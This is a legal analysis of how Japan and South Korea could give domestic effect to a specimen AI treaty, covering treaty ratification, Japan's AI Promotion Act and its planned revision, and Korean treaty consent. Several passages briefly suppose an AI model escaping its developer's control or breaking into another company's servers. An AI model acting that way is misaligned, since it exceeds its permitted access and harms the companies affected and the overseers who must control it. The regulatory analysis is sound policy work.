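Article 31 of the Constitution allows criminal penalties only "according to procedure established by law", which lawyers take to mean that a statute must define both the offence and the punishment. Article 73(6) bars cabinet orders from including penalties unless a statute authorises them, and Article 11 of the Cabinet Act applies the same rule to provisions that impose duties or restrict rights. After ratifying an AI agreement, the Cabinet would therefore need a statute delegating the power before it could impose the agreement's duties by cabinet order.

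A lawyer might argue that a treaty approved by the Diet counts as a "law" under Article 31. That argument could work only for a treaty that defined an offence and fixed the sentence, and the specimen agreement leaves both to each state.

International commitments do not enlarge a ministry's powers under existing statutes either. In 1968 the organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai applied to export 19 items, according to the case record published by the Courts of Japan. The trade ministry refused, in line with COCOM, an informal arrangement among Western states to keep strategic goods from communist countries. The organisers sued for one million yen. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court found the refusal unlawful because the export rules allowed refusals for economic reasons, but not for compliance with COCOM. It dismissed the claim because it did not consider the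 officials negligent. COCOM was not a treaty, but a court could likewise find that a ministry acted unlawfully if it tried to enforce an AI agreement under an unsuitable statute.

A ratified agreement would nevertheless bind the Japanese state. Supreme Court justices Miyazaki and Uga argued this in a 2021 dissent on the rule that married couples must share a surname. They wrote that a treaty provision can have domestic effect and bind the Diet, the government and the courts even if individuals cannot invoke it directly. On this view, which matches the prevailing academic theory, a Diet that had approved the specimen agreement would have a duty under domestic law to pass the necessary legislation. That duty would be hard to enforce because a court cannot write the statute.

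### Legislating before ratification

Japanese governments largely avoid these problems by passing the necessary laws before they ratify. Makoto Matsuda, whose 2011 article on treaty procedure Tezuka quotes, calls this practice "implementing-legislation-perfectionism" (*kanzen tanpo shugi*). Matsuda reported that officials try to ensure that every treaty has complete implementing laws, and that Japan hardly ever applies a treaty directly without them. The judges in the pork case made a similar finding about Japan's general practice.

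Japan, for example, changed its domestic law before ratifying the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which it signed in 2007. The government was preparing to seek the Diet's approval in 2009, but disability groups objected that domestic law was not ready. The Diet then revised the basic law on disability in 2011 and passed a law against discrimination in June 2013. It approved the convention that December, and Japan ratified it in January 2014. Japan also legislated before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

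Companies' duties depended on the statute. The convention requires states to ensure "reasonable accommodation", such as a ramp for a customer who uses a wheelchair. The 2013 law required public bodies to provide it but required private businesses only to try. The Diet later made the duty binding on businesses from April 2024, ten years after ratification.

Passing legislation first also makes courts less likely to apply a treaty directly. The judges in the pork case reasoned that if Japan has passed laws to carry out a treaty obligation, it generally does not expect courts to apply the treaty directly. A developer could make the same argument about an AI agreement, and prosecutors would have to rely on what the implementing statute contained.

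The practice works less well when a treaty's requirements change after ratification. Matsuda makes this criticism of human rights treaties, whose supervisory committees develop their interpretation over time. It would apply equally to an AI agreement whose members could later lower the compute threshold. If they did, the Diet would have to amend the Japanese statute, unless the statute let the government adjust the threshold by delegated rule.

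### Duties 1 and 5 on the treaty text alone

Suppose Japan ratified the specimen agreement without passing a statute, and a developer in Tokyo then started a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations without notifying anyone.

Duty 1 has a precise threshold, but it would probably fail both of the court's conditions. It requires states to "ensure" that developers give notice, which suggests that the parties expected national legislation. It also does not specify which agency should receive the notice, how far in advance developers must give it, or what it must contain. A developer could reasonably ask whether the operations of a run that failed and was restarted count toward the threshold.

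Better drafting could solve some of these problems. The agreement could state that "developers shall notify" a named authority 30 days in advance, and the government could tell the Diet that it expected the clause to apply directly, as it did with the tariff schedule. A court might then accept that developers had a legal duty, but the agreement would still provide no penalty for failing to notify.

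Without a statute that allows it, the government might not even be able to sue. In 2002 the Supreme Court threw out a case in which the city of Takarazuka tried to enforce a stop-work order that the builder of a pachinko parlour (a gambling arcade) had ignored. The court held that public authorities cannot ask the courts to make citizens obey administrative duties unless a statute specifically provides for such a suit.

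The Takarazuka ruling would be an even greater obstacle to duty 5, which also concerns an order to stop. Duty 5 does not specify which official may give the order or what evidence is needed, so a court could hardly call it complete. It requires a penalty without fixing one, and Article 31 prevents a judge from inventing a criminal penalty. If a minister told the developer to halt the run, the developer could lawfully continue.

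The agreement might still influence a private lawsuit. In 1999 a court in Hamamatsu awarded damages under ordinary tort law to a Brazilian woman whom a jeweller had turned away for being a foreigner. Hamamoto counts this as indirectly applying a treaty to a dispute between private parties. Someone harmed by an AI system could likewise argue that a developer was negligent because it ignored the safeguards in a treaty that Japan had ratified. The court would award damages under the Civil Code, and only after the harm had occurred.

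## Japan: placing duties on developers through the AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act, Japan's general law on AI, is the obvious statute for implementing an AI agreement's duties. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. Under the Act, officials can ask developers to do things but cannot compel them. The government is preparing a bill that would change this for the most capable AI services.

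### What the Act contains

The Act is mainly meant to promote AI. The Cabinet Office explains it by saying that Japan was slow to develop and use the technology and that many people were anxious about its risks. The Act set up an AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister, that includes every Cabinet minister. It also requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan.

Under Article 7, companies that develop or offer AI products and services, or use AI in their business, must cooperate with the AI policies of national and local government. The wording is mandatory, but the Act does not define cooperation, and a company that refuses faces no legal consequence.

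Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms. Under Article 16, officials collect information on how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which its improper use has infringed someone's rights. Based on their findings, they offer businesses "guidance, advice, the provision of information and other necessary measures", as the Act is quoted in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the planned revision.

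Article 16 does not oblige companies to answer questions, hand over documents or stop training runs. The Act has no criminal penalties and, as the law firm White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* notes, no monetary ones. A supplementary provision requires the government to review the Act as international and social conditions change.

### The AI Basic Plan

The AI Basic Plan sets priorities for ministries and places no duties on companies. The aim stated in a draft outline of the first plan was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government completed the plan in December 2025 and began revising it almost immediately. At a headquarters meeting on 19 December, Takaichi asked for a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets and institutional reforms. According to a Cabinet Office paper of April 2026, working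 groups met in February and March on six subjects, including how to strengthen the AI Safety Institute.

The government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Its staff evaluate the safety of AI models and publish testing guides, but they have no power to regulate. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the institute's expansion among Japan's AI policies for 2026.

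The government released the draft revision of the plan in June 2026. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report, officials had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when they warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In the draft, the government also promised to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers.

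### How administrative guidance works

Japanese officials often use administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), which means requesting or recommending that a company do something no law requires. The company may lawfully decline. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, guidance must concern the agency's own field and seek action or restraint from specified persons. A guideline for a whole industry doesn't meet this definition because it has no specific addressee, but a call from the Cabinet Office asking one developer to follow that guideline does.

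Companies usually comply, partly because they expect to need the same officials later. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo soon gave way. AI developers depend less on import quotas, but many want government contracts. Hogan Lovells expects the government's own AI platform, Gennai, to set de facto standards for suppliers. The government planned to open it to more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026.

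Public opinion can also make it hard for a company to refuse a government request. On 6 May 2011, two months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut down its Hamaoka nuclear plant, which is in an earthquake-prone area. Kan had no statutory power to order the shutdown. The company agreed three days later, and the plant's last running reactor stopped on 14 May. A Tokyo developer might comply as quickly if a prime minister asked it to halt a dangerous training run, at least after a frightening accident.

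The Administrative Procedure Act restricts the pressure that officials can apply:

- They may not treat a company worse because it declined a request (Article 32).
- If they cannot use a licensing power, or do not intend to, they may not hint at using it to make a company comply (Article 34).
- They must explain the purpose and content of the request and who is responsible for it, and in most cases must put it in writing if the company asks (Article 35).
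- Before making the same request of several companies, they must normally publish the common terms (Article 36).

The Supreme Court had already set a limit in 1985, in a case where Tokyo officials withheld approval for an apartment building while urging the builder to settle a dispute with its neighbours. The court held that such a delay becomes unlawful, barring special circumstances, once the builder has seriously and clearly refused to cooperate. A threat like the one against Sumitomo would therefore be unlawful today, though a company might struggle to prove that officials had made it.

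### From an international text to a company

The expert bodies that prepared the AI Promotion Act, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 (the AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation), intended it to bring international standards to companies. In February 2025 they proposed that the state write a guideline based on the Hiroshima process and that businesses cooperate with it. Article 13 gives effect to the first proposal and Article 7 to the second.

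Japan had used a similar route before the Act. The G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023, and in April 2024 two ministries issued their *AI Guidelines for Business*, which incorporated the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI. That took less than six months, including a public consultation.

The government can move faster when it chooses to. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, said the government allowed less than a week for comments on the draft AI Basic Plan in June 2026, and asked for about a month instead. It said the government had consulted in a similar way on its guideline for the proper development and use of AI. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least 30 days for comments on delegated rules, but the consultation on the plan was voluntary.

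If Japan wanted to act on the incident-sharing promise in the non-binding Paris declaration, the Cabinet Office could draft a paragraph asking developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, consult on it for a week and have the strategy headquarters adopt it. Officials could then contact the handful of companies that offer frontier models in Japan. This could take about a month. It would not need a vote in the Diet because the paragraph would create no legal duty.

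Routine updates take longer. On 30 October 2026 the communications ministry's expert panel began revising the *AI Guidelines for Business*, with publication due in March 2027. The new version is to cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), the ministry proposed measures to limit agents' permissions and stop them when they malfunction, with separate advice for developers, providers and users. A developer might therefore adopt a stopping mechanism by the spring without being legally required to use it.

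Guidance can also address foreign companies. In August 2026 the government published principles on disclosing training data that also cover overseas operators serving Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). The draft was explicitly non-binding (Japan Today, *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*).

### When companies do not cooperate

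The best evidence of this approach's limits is a November 2026 statement by the Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act, which said that the state had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. The working group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so readers cannot tell whether a frontier developer refused to discuss a serious risk or a small company ignored a questionnaire. It was also arguing for stronger powers, which gave it a reason to mention refusals. Even so, a treaty duty to report incidents would fail in the same way if developers could ignore it.

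There is less evidence on how Article 16 has been used against harmful services. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026*, a brief trade article, dates the first use of the Act's soft powers to January 2026, when authorities responded to sexual deepfakes made with AI. It describes public naming as the Act's main sanction. Article 16 does not mention naming, though officials could perhaps justify it as "the provision of information".

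Publicity does not always make businesses comply. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the governor of Osaka publicly named pachinko parlours that had ignored requests to close, and some stayed open anyway. The Diet amended the pandemic law in February 2021 so that governors could order businesses to close or shorten their hours and courts could fine those that disobeyed. The government now proposes a similar change for AI.

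### The working group's first two meetings

The working group has seven members, including legal scholars, an AI researcher, practising lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members said that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others. The minutes do not name speakers, but they include the view that the law should perhaps require some disclosures.

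Members also pointed out that Article 16 presupposes that someone's rights have already been infringed, and they discussed whether the state should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. One remark was that sector laws regulate the use of AI, so no rules cover the stage at which companies develop and experiment with models, which includes training runs.

Some members urged caution. They said that a company unsure whether the law applies to it might hold back from useful work, and that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies. The group also raised emergency orders, immediate penalties for dangerous conduct, and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from developers nobody can identify.

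On 11 November officials presented a draft that limited new binding rules to certain risks from AI above a given level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. For AI within its scope, the draft proposed a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. Officials gave priority to companies that provide AI as a service, and left open how to regulate the research, development and service stages.

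According to a Kyodo report relayed by IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), the government had yet to decide which companies to regulate. The choice was difficult because different companies may do the basic research, build the model and serve the user. The report added that the government planned to publish its overall reform package by the end of the year.

### The outlines of 18 and 27 November

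Officials circulated a fuller outline on 18 November instead of holding a meeting. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) gives a detailed account. The outline separated compulsory reports of serious harm from reports that the state could demand. It also expanded the AI Safety Institute's role to an unspecified extent.

The working group rejected direct regulation of AI development or use. A company that failed to take adequate safety measures would face penalties only if it then defied the state, for example by withholding a required report or disobeying an order. The group called these penalties "indirect".

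The law would cover a service if its AI were capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons, and if people in Japan used the service to some extent. Foreign providers whose services met both tests would have the same duties as Japanese providers. A company that merely built someone else's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties, because the working group thought the original provider was better placed to make the model safe.

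The capability threshold is undecided. For comparison, the working group looked at the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, and at American state laws, such as California's, that use 10^26. Some participants at the October meeting also supported measuring what a model can do, since developers will need less computing power over time to reach a given capability. Measuring capability is a sensible way to catch dangerous services, but it would not by itself identify every training run above the specimen agreement's threshold.

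On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* describes a duty on operators to report serious incidents, in addition to the duty to guard against cyberattacks. The government would be able to make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed the orders. It aims to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

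According to a Kyodo report relayed in Chinese two days later, companies would have to make their AI refuse questions about methods of cyberattack or the production of biological weapons, and prevent unexpected behaviour such as breaking into another company's servers. If the government found a company's safety measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then issue an order, and impose a penalty only if the company still refused. People who only use AI would not face penalties.

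### The reported fine and prison term

The size of the penalties remains unconfirmed, and the outline of 18 November specified neither their type nor their size. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safeguards. Faisal also expects the bill to reach the Diet in its 2027 ordinary session. But the article appeared on a small technology site, and neither the Jiji nor the Kyodo report gives figures or mentions inspections.

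If the figure is right, the fine alone would not deter a well-funded developer. If 100,000 AI chips cost $2 each per hour to run, the cluster would cost $200,000 an hour, and the maximum fine would equal the cost of about three hours of training. The risk of prison would probably matter more to executives in Japan, and a company could lose customers after a public finding that it had defied a safety order.

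Collecting even a small fine from a company with no office or assets in Japan would be difficult. Japan has faced this problem with other online services, and since April 2021 it has required foreign companies that must register or file a notification under the Telecommunications Business Act to appoint a representative in the country. A similar rule in the AI law would give officials someone to deliver an order to. The government could also try to block a service or discourage its use, but the reports on the bill outline do not mention such powers.

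### What the companies asked for

Three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan) spoke to the working group on 11 November. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers. The papers from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, show how differently developers view binding rules.

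Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested legally required incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report, and asked that reports under the Hiroshima process count towards the Japanese duty. Shared reporting would suit an international agreement well, because a developer could send the same incident report to each participating government.

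Google warned against rigid rules for frontier AI and opposed duties that apply before a company offers a model. It argued that any reporting duty should fit Japan's existing rules on cyber incidents and cover mainly events that caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size or nationality and whether or not its models were open-weight.

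SB Intuitions was most concerned about trade secrets and foreign competition. It asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to apply the rules as effectively to services run from abroad. Otherwise, it argued, companies that took precautions in Japan would bear most of the burden.

The outline of 18 November accommodated many of these requests. It promised to protect trade secrets, align the rules with foreign law and avoid duplicate reports, and it included foreign providers. Google's opposition to duties before release conflicts most directly with the specimen agreement, since duty 1 requires notice before training begins.

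### Duties 1, 2 and 5 under the Act and the revision

| Specimen duty | AI Promotion Act today | Revision as outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice before large training runs | Officials may ask for notice | Officials could demand some reports, but developers would have no general duty to give notice |
| 2. Incident reports within 72 hours | Officials may ask for reports | Covered providers must report serious incidents; no deadline announced |
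| 5. Stop on government order | Officials may ask a developer to stop | Officials could order safety measures, but perhaps not a halt to training |

Under the present Act, the government could put all three duties into a guideline and ask developers to follow them, and many probably would. But Japan would have promised its treaty partners to "ensure" compliance, and it could not keep that promise if one large developer declined.

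The revision comes closest to carrying out duty 2. To match the specimen agreement fully, it would need to define a serious incident and set a 72-hour deadline. The Diet could leave both to a delegated rule. Google's proposal to focus on harm that has already occurred in Japan would make the duty narrower than an international agreement might require. It could exclude incidents such as a model's failed attempt to break into a foreign company's network.

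Duty 1 fits less well. The state's power to demand reports would help if officials already knew about a training run and had reason to fear serious harm, but advance notice is meant to tell them about runs they do not yet know of. The two proposed tests also work poorly before training, when nobody has measured the model's capabilities and it has no users.

For duty 5, the power to issue orders would improve on today's Act. A statute would set the penalty for breaking an order, as Article 31 of the Constitution requires for criminal punishment. However, the reported purpose of an order is to make a provider take safety measures for its service. An order to withdraw a dangerous service might fit that purpose, but a court could find that an order to stop training the company's next model went beyond it, unless the Diet wrote that power into the bill.

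The usual sequence may also be too slow for an emergency. Except in urgent cases, the Administrative Procedure Act generally gives a company a chance to explain itself before an agency issues an order against it. If officials must make a recommendation first, a developer could finish part of the run while they waited for its answer. The Diet could solve this by allowing emergency orders, an option raised at the October meeting but not included in the reported outlines. A developer could then challenge an order in court. Suing would not automatically suspend the order, so the developer would need to ask the judge for a stay.

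### Models that never become services

The outlines regulate companies that provide AI services, so they may not cover a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use, such as writing software or running experiments. The model could still cause harm if it escaped the company's control, if it helped an employee with an attack, or if thieves stole its weights.

The law might cover a company such as OpenAI because of its public chatbot. The government could then argue that the duty to take safety measures extends to the company's unreleased models. But that reading is doubtful, because the working group chose its tests to single out services that people in Japan use. A Japanese start-up that had trained a model but offered no service would have an even stronger argument that the law did not apply to it.

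The Diet could close this gap with a separate rule for anyone who trains a model in Japan using more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they plan to release it. The rule could require developers to notify the Cabinet Office and allow the government to order them to stop. This would be the first statutory duty on AI training itself, and the working group described that form of regulation as inappropriate in its November outline.

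## South Korea: National Assembly consent and the domestic force of treaties

South Korea's President concludes and ratifies treaties under Article 73 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987). The single-chamber National Assembly must consent to the kinds of treaty listed in Article 60(1). Under Article 6(1), duly concluded and promulgated treaties have "the same effect as the domestic laws". The approval rules resemble Japan's, but treaties in force rank lower in South Korean law than in Japanese law.

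### From the Foreign Ministry to the official gazette

The ministries responsible for a subject first decide whether South Korea needs to join a treaty on it. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, in *Treaty Making by the ROK*, describes the steps that follow for a multilateral treaty:

1. The Foreign Ministry's International Legal Affairs Bureau prepares a Korean text and considers what legislation the treaty would need.
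2. The Ministry of Government Legislation, the government's legal office, reviews the text and decides whether the Assembly must consent.
3. The vice ministers discuss the treaty, and then the State Council, a cabinet that the President chairs, deliberates on it.
4. The foreign minister, the prime minister and the President approve the text, and a representative signs it.
5. If the treaty needs consent, the government submits a ratification bill to the Assembly.
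6. The government deposits its instrument of ratification and promulgates the treaty in the official gazette. Without promulgation the treaty has no domestic effect.

The Assembly decides by a majority of the members present, and a majority of all members must attend. With 300 seats, 76 votes could be enough. An ordinary bill needs the same majority, so a government that can win consent to an AI agreement can normally pass the implementing statute too. But the President may return a bill, and the Assembly then needs two-thirds of the members present to pass it again. Unfinished business carries over from one session to the next until the Assembly's four-year term ends, so opponents gain less from delay than they do in Japan.

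National Assembly members can accept or reject a treaty but cannot amend it. Later changes to a treaty go through the same steps as the original. If the parties to the specimen agreement lowered its compute threshold, the Ministry of Government Legislation would have to decide again whether the Assembly must consent.

A ministry or agency may also sign an arrangement with its foreign counterpart without going through these steps. Under the Foreign Ministry's guidelines, such arrangements may not create legal rights or obligations for states, and should include a clause making all activities subject to available funds and domestic law. South Korea's AI safety institute could use one to exchange test results with a foreign institute, but not to promise that developers will report incidents.

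### The treaties that need consent

Article 60(1) lists seven kinds of treaty:

- treaties on mutual assistance or mutual security
- treaties concerning important international organisations
- treaties of friendship, trade and navigation
- treaties that restrict sovereignty
- peace treaties
- treaties that place an important financial obligation on the state or the people
- treaties related to legislative matters

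Treaties on legislative matters are the most important kind for AI. Article 37(2) allows the state to restrict citizens' freedoms only by statute, and Article 12(1) applies the same rule to punishment. A treaty that requires the state to compel companies therefore concerns legislative matters.

| Specimen duty | Relevant category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice before large training runs | Legislative matters | Only a statute can compel a developer to give notice |
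| 2. Incident reports within 72 hours | Legislative matters | Only a statute can compel a developer to report |
| 3. International inspectors | Sovereignty; legislative matters | Foreign officials would enter private premises without the owner's consent |
| 4. Export licences | Legislative matters, on a broad reading | Existing export law may already supply the licensing power |
| 5. Stop on government order | Legislative matters | The duty restricts property and business, and requires a penalty |

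The Constitution does not define "legislative matters". The phrase can be read broadly, to cover every subject that only a statute may regulate, or more narrowly, to cover only treaties that oblige the Assembly to change the law. The choice of reading could decide whether duty 4 needs consent if it stands alone in a separate agreement. It could also affect duties 1 and 2 to the extent that the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI statute, already provides for them. Japan's Ohira principles settle this point by including treaties that only require existing law to stay in place.

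The whole specimen agreement would need consent on either reading, because duties 3 and 5 require powers well beyond ordinary business regulation. If the agreement set up an international inspectorate, the category on important international organisations might apply as well.

### The dispute over who decides

South Korea had concluded 3,379 treaties by January 2021, of which only 707, or 20.9 percent, had received Assembly consent, according to Na in *The 'Treaty Ratification Consent Right' in a Difficult Position*. The total had reached 3,570 by the end of 2024, according to Yun (2025) in *Dualist Dilemma in International Human Rights Law at the Korean Constitutional Court*. The Foreign Ministry's published statistics separate bilateral from multilateral treaties but do not show how many received consent, so the 2021 figure remains the best guide to the current share.

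Many treaties deal with routine matters such as visas and development loans, so a low share of treaties sent to the Assembly does not prove that governments avoid it. Critics object mainly that the executive decides which treaties to submit. In 2016 opposition parties asked the government to seek consent for the deployment of THAAD, an American missile defence system, and the government refused. Similar arguments arose over an agreement to share military information with Japan and a secret military agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

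National Assembly members have tried since 1992 to pass a general act on treaty procedure. The version the foreign affairs committee took up in 2021 would have required the government to submit its plans for a treaty and report on the talks. Its sponsor, Hong Ik-pyo, was the ruling party's policy chief, and Na thought it had a good chance of passing. The foreign minister, Chung Eui-yong, opposed it as an excessive restriction on the President's powers, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Trade treaties are an exception, because a 2012 act requires the government to report to the Assembly on trade negotiations.

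In 2007 the Constitutional Court dismissed a case in which several members of the National Assembly complained that the government had withheld agreements on rice imports from the Assembly. The court held that individual members could not sue to defend a power that belongs to the Assembly as a whole. A governing party with a majority can therefore keep the Assembly from suing.

The court considers more than an agreement's title. In 1999 it held that the agreement on the status of American forces in South Korea needed consent, even though its name suggested an executive agreement, because it imposed financial burdens and dealt with legislative matters. In 2019 the court found that a 2015 settlement with Japan was not a treaty. The settlement concerned the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. The two governments had announced it orally and in vague terms,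 without the usual treaty procedure.

### The 2025 investment memorandum

In July 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The two governments signed a memorandum on 14 November. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) divides the sum into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other sectors, including semiconductors and AI.

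The terms of South Korea's memorandum resemble those of Japan's, including the American president's choice of investments and the consequences of declining one. According to the unofficial Korean translation, South Korea need not provide more than $20 billion in a year. Paragraph 25 states that the memorandum is not legally binding, and paragraph 27 recognises that each country may need to pass laws before it can carry out the terms.

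The government relied on paragraph 25. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok told the Assembly's budget committee on 6 November that the deal was a memorandum and did not need ratification, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim*. *Korea-US joint fact sheet does not require Assembly ratification* (2025) reports that Foreign Minister Cho Hyun later said the United States had preferred a memorandum from the start.

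The opposition People Power Party relied on the clause about important financial obligations. At a committee meeting on 17 November, its member Park Dae-chul asked whether the Assembly had ever failed to vote on an agreement that burdened the public in this way. The burden was about 510 trillion won, roughly 70 percent of the government's 2026 budget. Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol replied that ratification would bind South Korea but not the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee*. A ruling-party member called ratification an "own goal".

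Koo's argument is legally weak, because the Assembly's consent is a domestic act and would not turn a text that both governments had declared non-binding into a treaty. But a vote might have made renegotiation politically harder, which seems to have been the ruling party's real concern. The government's stronger argument was that Article 60(1) covers only treaties, and the 2019 ruling shows that the Constitutional Court takes this limit seriously. The opposition's best argument was based on the clause's purpose, which is to give the Assembly control over large commitments of public money.

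The government needed the Assembly's approval for the money in any case. Article 58 requires the Assembly's agreement before the government issues national bonds or makes contracts that create financial obligations outside the budget. The government also needed a statute to set up an investment fund. The opposition's floor leader asked why a non-binding memorandum required a binding law (The Asia Business Daily's *First Budget of the Lee Administration... Populist Spending Will Be Removed*). It did because officials need domestic authority to raise and spend money, even if they owe nothing to a foreign government.

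The special act took about seven months to come into force after the signing:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | The two governments sign the memorandum |
| 26 November 2025 | The ruling Democratic Party introduces the bill |
| 12 March 2026 | The Assembly passes it |
| 17 March 2026 | The government promulgates the act |
| 9 June 2026 | The government approves the act's enforcement decree (a delegated rule) |
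| 17 or 18 June 2026 (accounts differ) | The act takes effect |

The United States had agreed to backdate its tariff cuts to the first day of the month in which the bill reached the Assembly. The Asia Business Daily reported that the United States cut the tariff on Korean cars to 15 percent in early December. The bill then stalled, and in January President Trump threatened to raise tariffs to 25 percent. The Assembly passed the bill by 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026).

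The act gives the Assembly more control over individual investments than the memorandum does. Jun (2026), in a briefing for the POSCO Research Institute, explains that one government committee checks whether an investment makes commercial sense and another decides whether to proceed. Officials must report to an Assembly committee before opening talks with the Americans on a project. If they want to back an unprofitable project for reasons such as national security, they must first get the Assembly committee's consent.

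These arrangements slowed the first investments. In August 2026 South Korea had not yet announced a project, while Japan had announced several under its less formal approach. Osterberg (2026), in *Continued Anticipation for Strategic Projects Under the U.S.-South Korea Investment MOU*, argues that the Korean structure is harder to undo. But the legal controls did not guarantee good practice. At an Assembly audit in October, members from both main parties criticised the new investment corporation for transferring $2.4 billion for an energy project in Texas before holding a required meeting of its risk management committee (Lee 2026, *Korea-US Strategic Investment Corp. grilled over risk management*).

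A government could use the same method for AI by signing a non-binding text without the Assembly's consent and then asking the Assembly for a statute that binds developers. Companies would face the same duties as under a treaty. Foreign partners would have a weaker guarantee, because South Korea would not be breaking a treaty if the Assembly later repealed the statute.

### The rank of a treaty

Article 6(1) gives treaties the same effect as "domestic laws", which in Korean usage could mean acts of the Assembly, presidential decrees or both.

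Yun explains that most constitutional scholars read Article 6(1) together with Article 60(1) and hold that a treaty ranks with statutes if the Assembly consented to it and lower if it did not. Chung (2020), in *Korea's Judicial Interpretation and Application of International Law*, gives treaties without consent the same rank as enforcement decrees and similar rules. Many international lawyers instead give all treaties the rank of statutes. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 40, which gives legislative power to the Assembly, because the President could then change a statute by signing an agreement that the Assembly never saw.

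The Supreme Court of Korea (2023) reasoned that the Refugee Convention has the same rank as statutes because the National Assembly consented to it in 1992. It also reasoned that courts may apply the convention's provisions directly, depending on their content and nature. Prosecutors in the case had charged a man with immigration offences and with deceiving officials, and the court dismissed their appeal.

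A treaty that ranks with statutes may be overridden by a later statute. In a report to the United Nations on the Convention against Torture, the government wrote that courts would settle conflicts by preferring the later or more specific law. In a report on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, however, it maintained that any law infringing the covenant's rights would be unconstitutional. The positions may differ because the covenant overlaps with the Constitution's list of rights, whereas an AI agreement would have little such overlap.

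If the Assembly consented to the specimen agreement in 2027 and passed a statute in 2029 that exempted research models from notice, a Korean court would probably apply the statute. A research laboratory could then train its model without giving notice. In Japan, where treaties outrank statutes, a court would have a basis for refusing to apply such an exemption. Either state would still have broken its promise to its treaty partners.

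### What the courts have done with trade treaties

North Jeolla province adopted an ordinance that required schools to give priority to Korean farm products in their meals and subsidised the purchases. According to Kim In-suk's article on the case, *WTO規範의 國內的 效力과 관련 國內法制의 改善方案*, the provincial superintendent of education challenged the ordinance. In September 2005 the Supreme Court declared it invalid because it favoured domestic products over imports, contrary to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The court reasoned that the agreement had the same effect as domestic law and therefore prevailed over a local ordinance. It reached the same result for South Gyeongsang province in 2008.

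Private companies have had less success. In 2006 the Korea Trade Commission decided on an anti-dumping duty of 29.41 percent for Shanghai ASA Ceramic, a Chinese exporter that it found had sold ceramic tiles too cheaply. The company asked the courts to cancel the duty, arguing that the duty broke the WTO's anti-dumping agreement. The Seoul Administrative Court examined the claim under that agreement and upheld the duty. In 2009 the Supreme Court also upheld the duty but held that a private party could not bring such a claim. It reasoned that the agreement created rights and obligations between states, which settle disputes about it through the WTO.

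In 2015, the court extended this reasoning to ordinary business regulation. Large retailers had objected to local rules that limited their opening hours and required them to close on certain days. They relied on the WTO agreement on services and South Korea's trade agreement with the European Union. The court held that the services agreement had no direct effect on private parties except in special circumstances.

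The successful claimant in the 2005 school-meals case was an official body, the superintendent, whereas the later claimants were companies. The superintendent also challenged an ordinance, which ranks below a statute. The ruling therefore confirms that a treaty can invalidate a lower-ranking rule, but it does not show that a treaty can override an act of the National Assembly or that a company can rely on a treaty in court.

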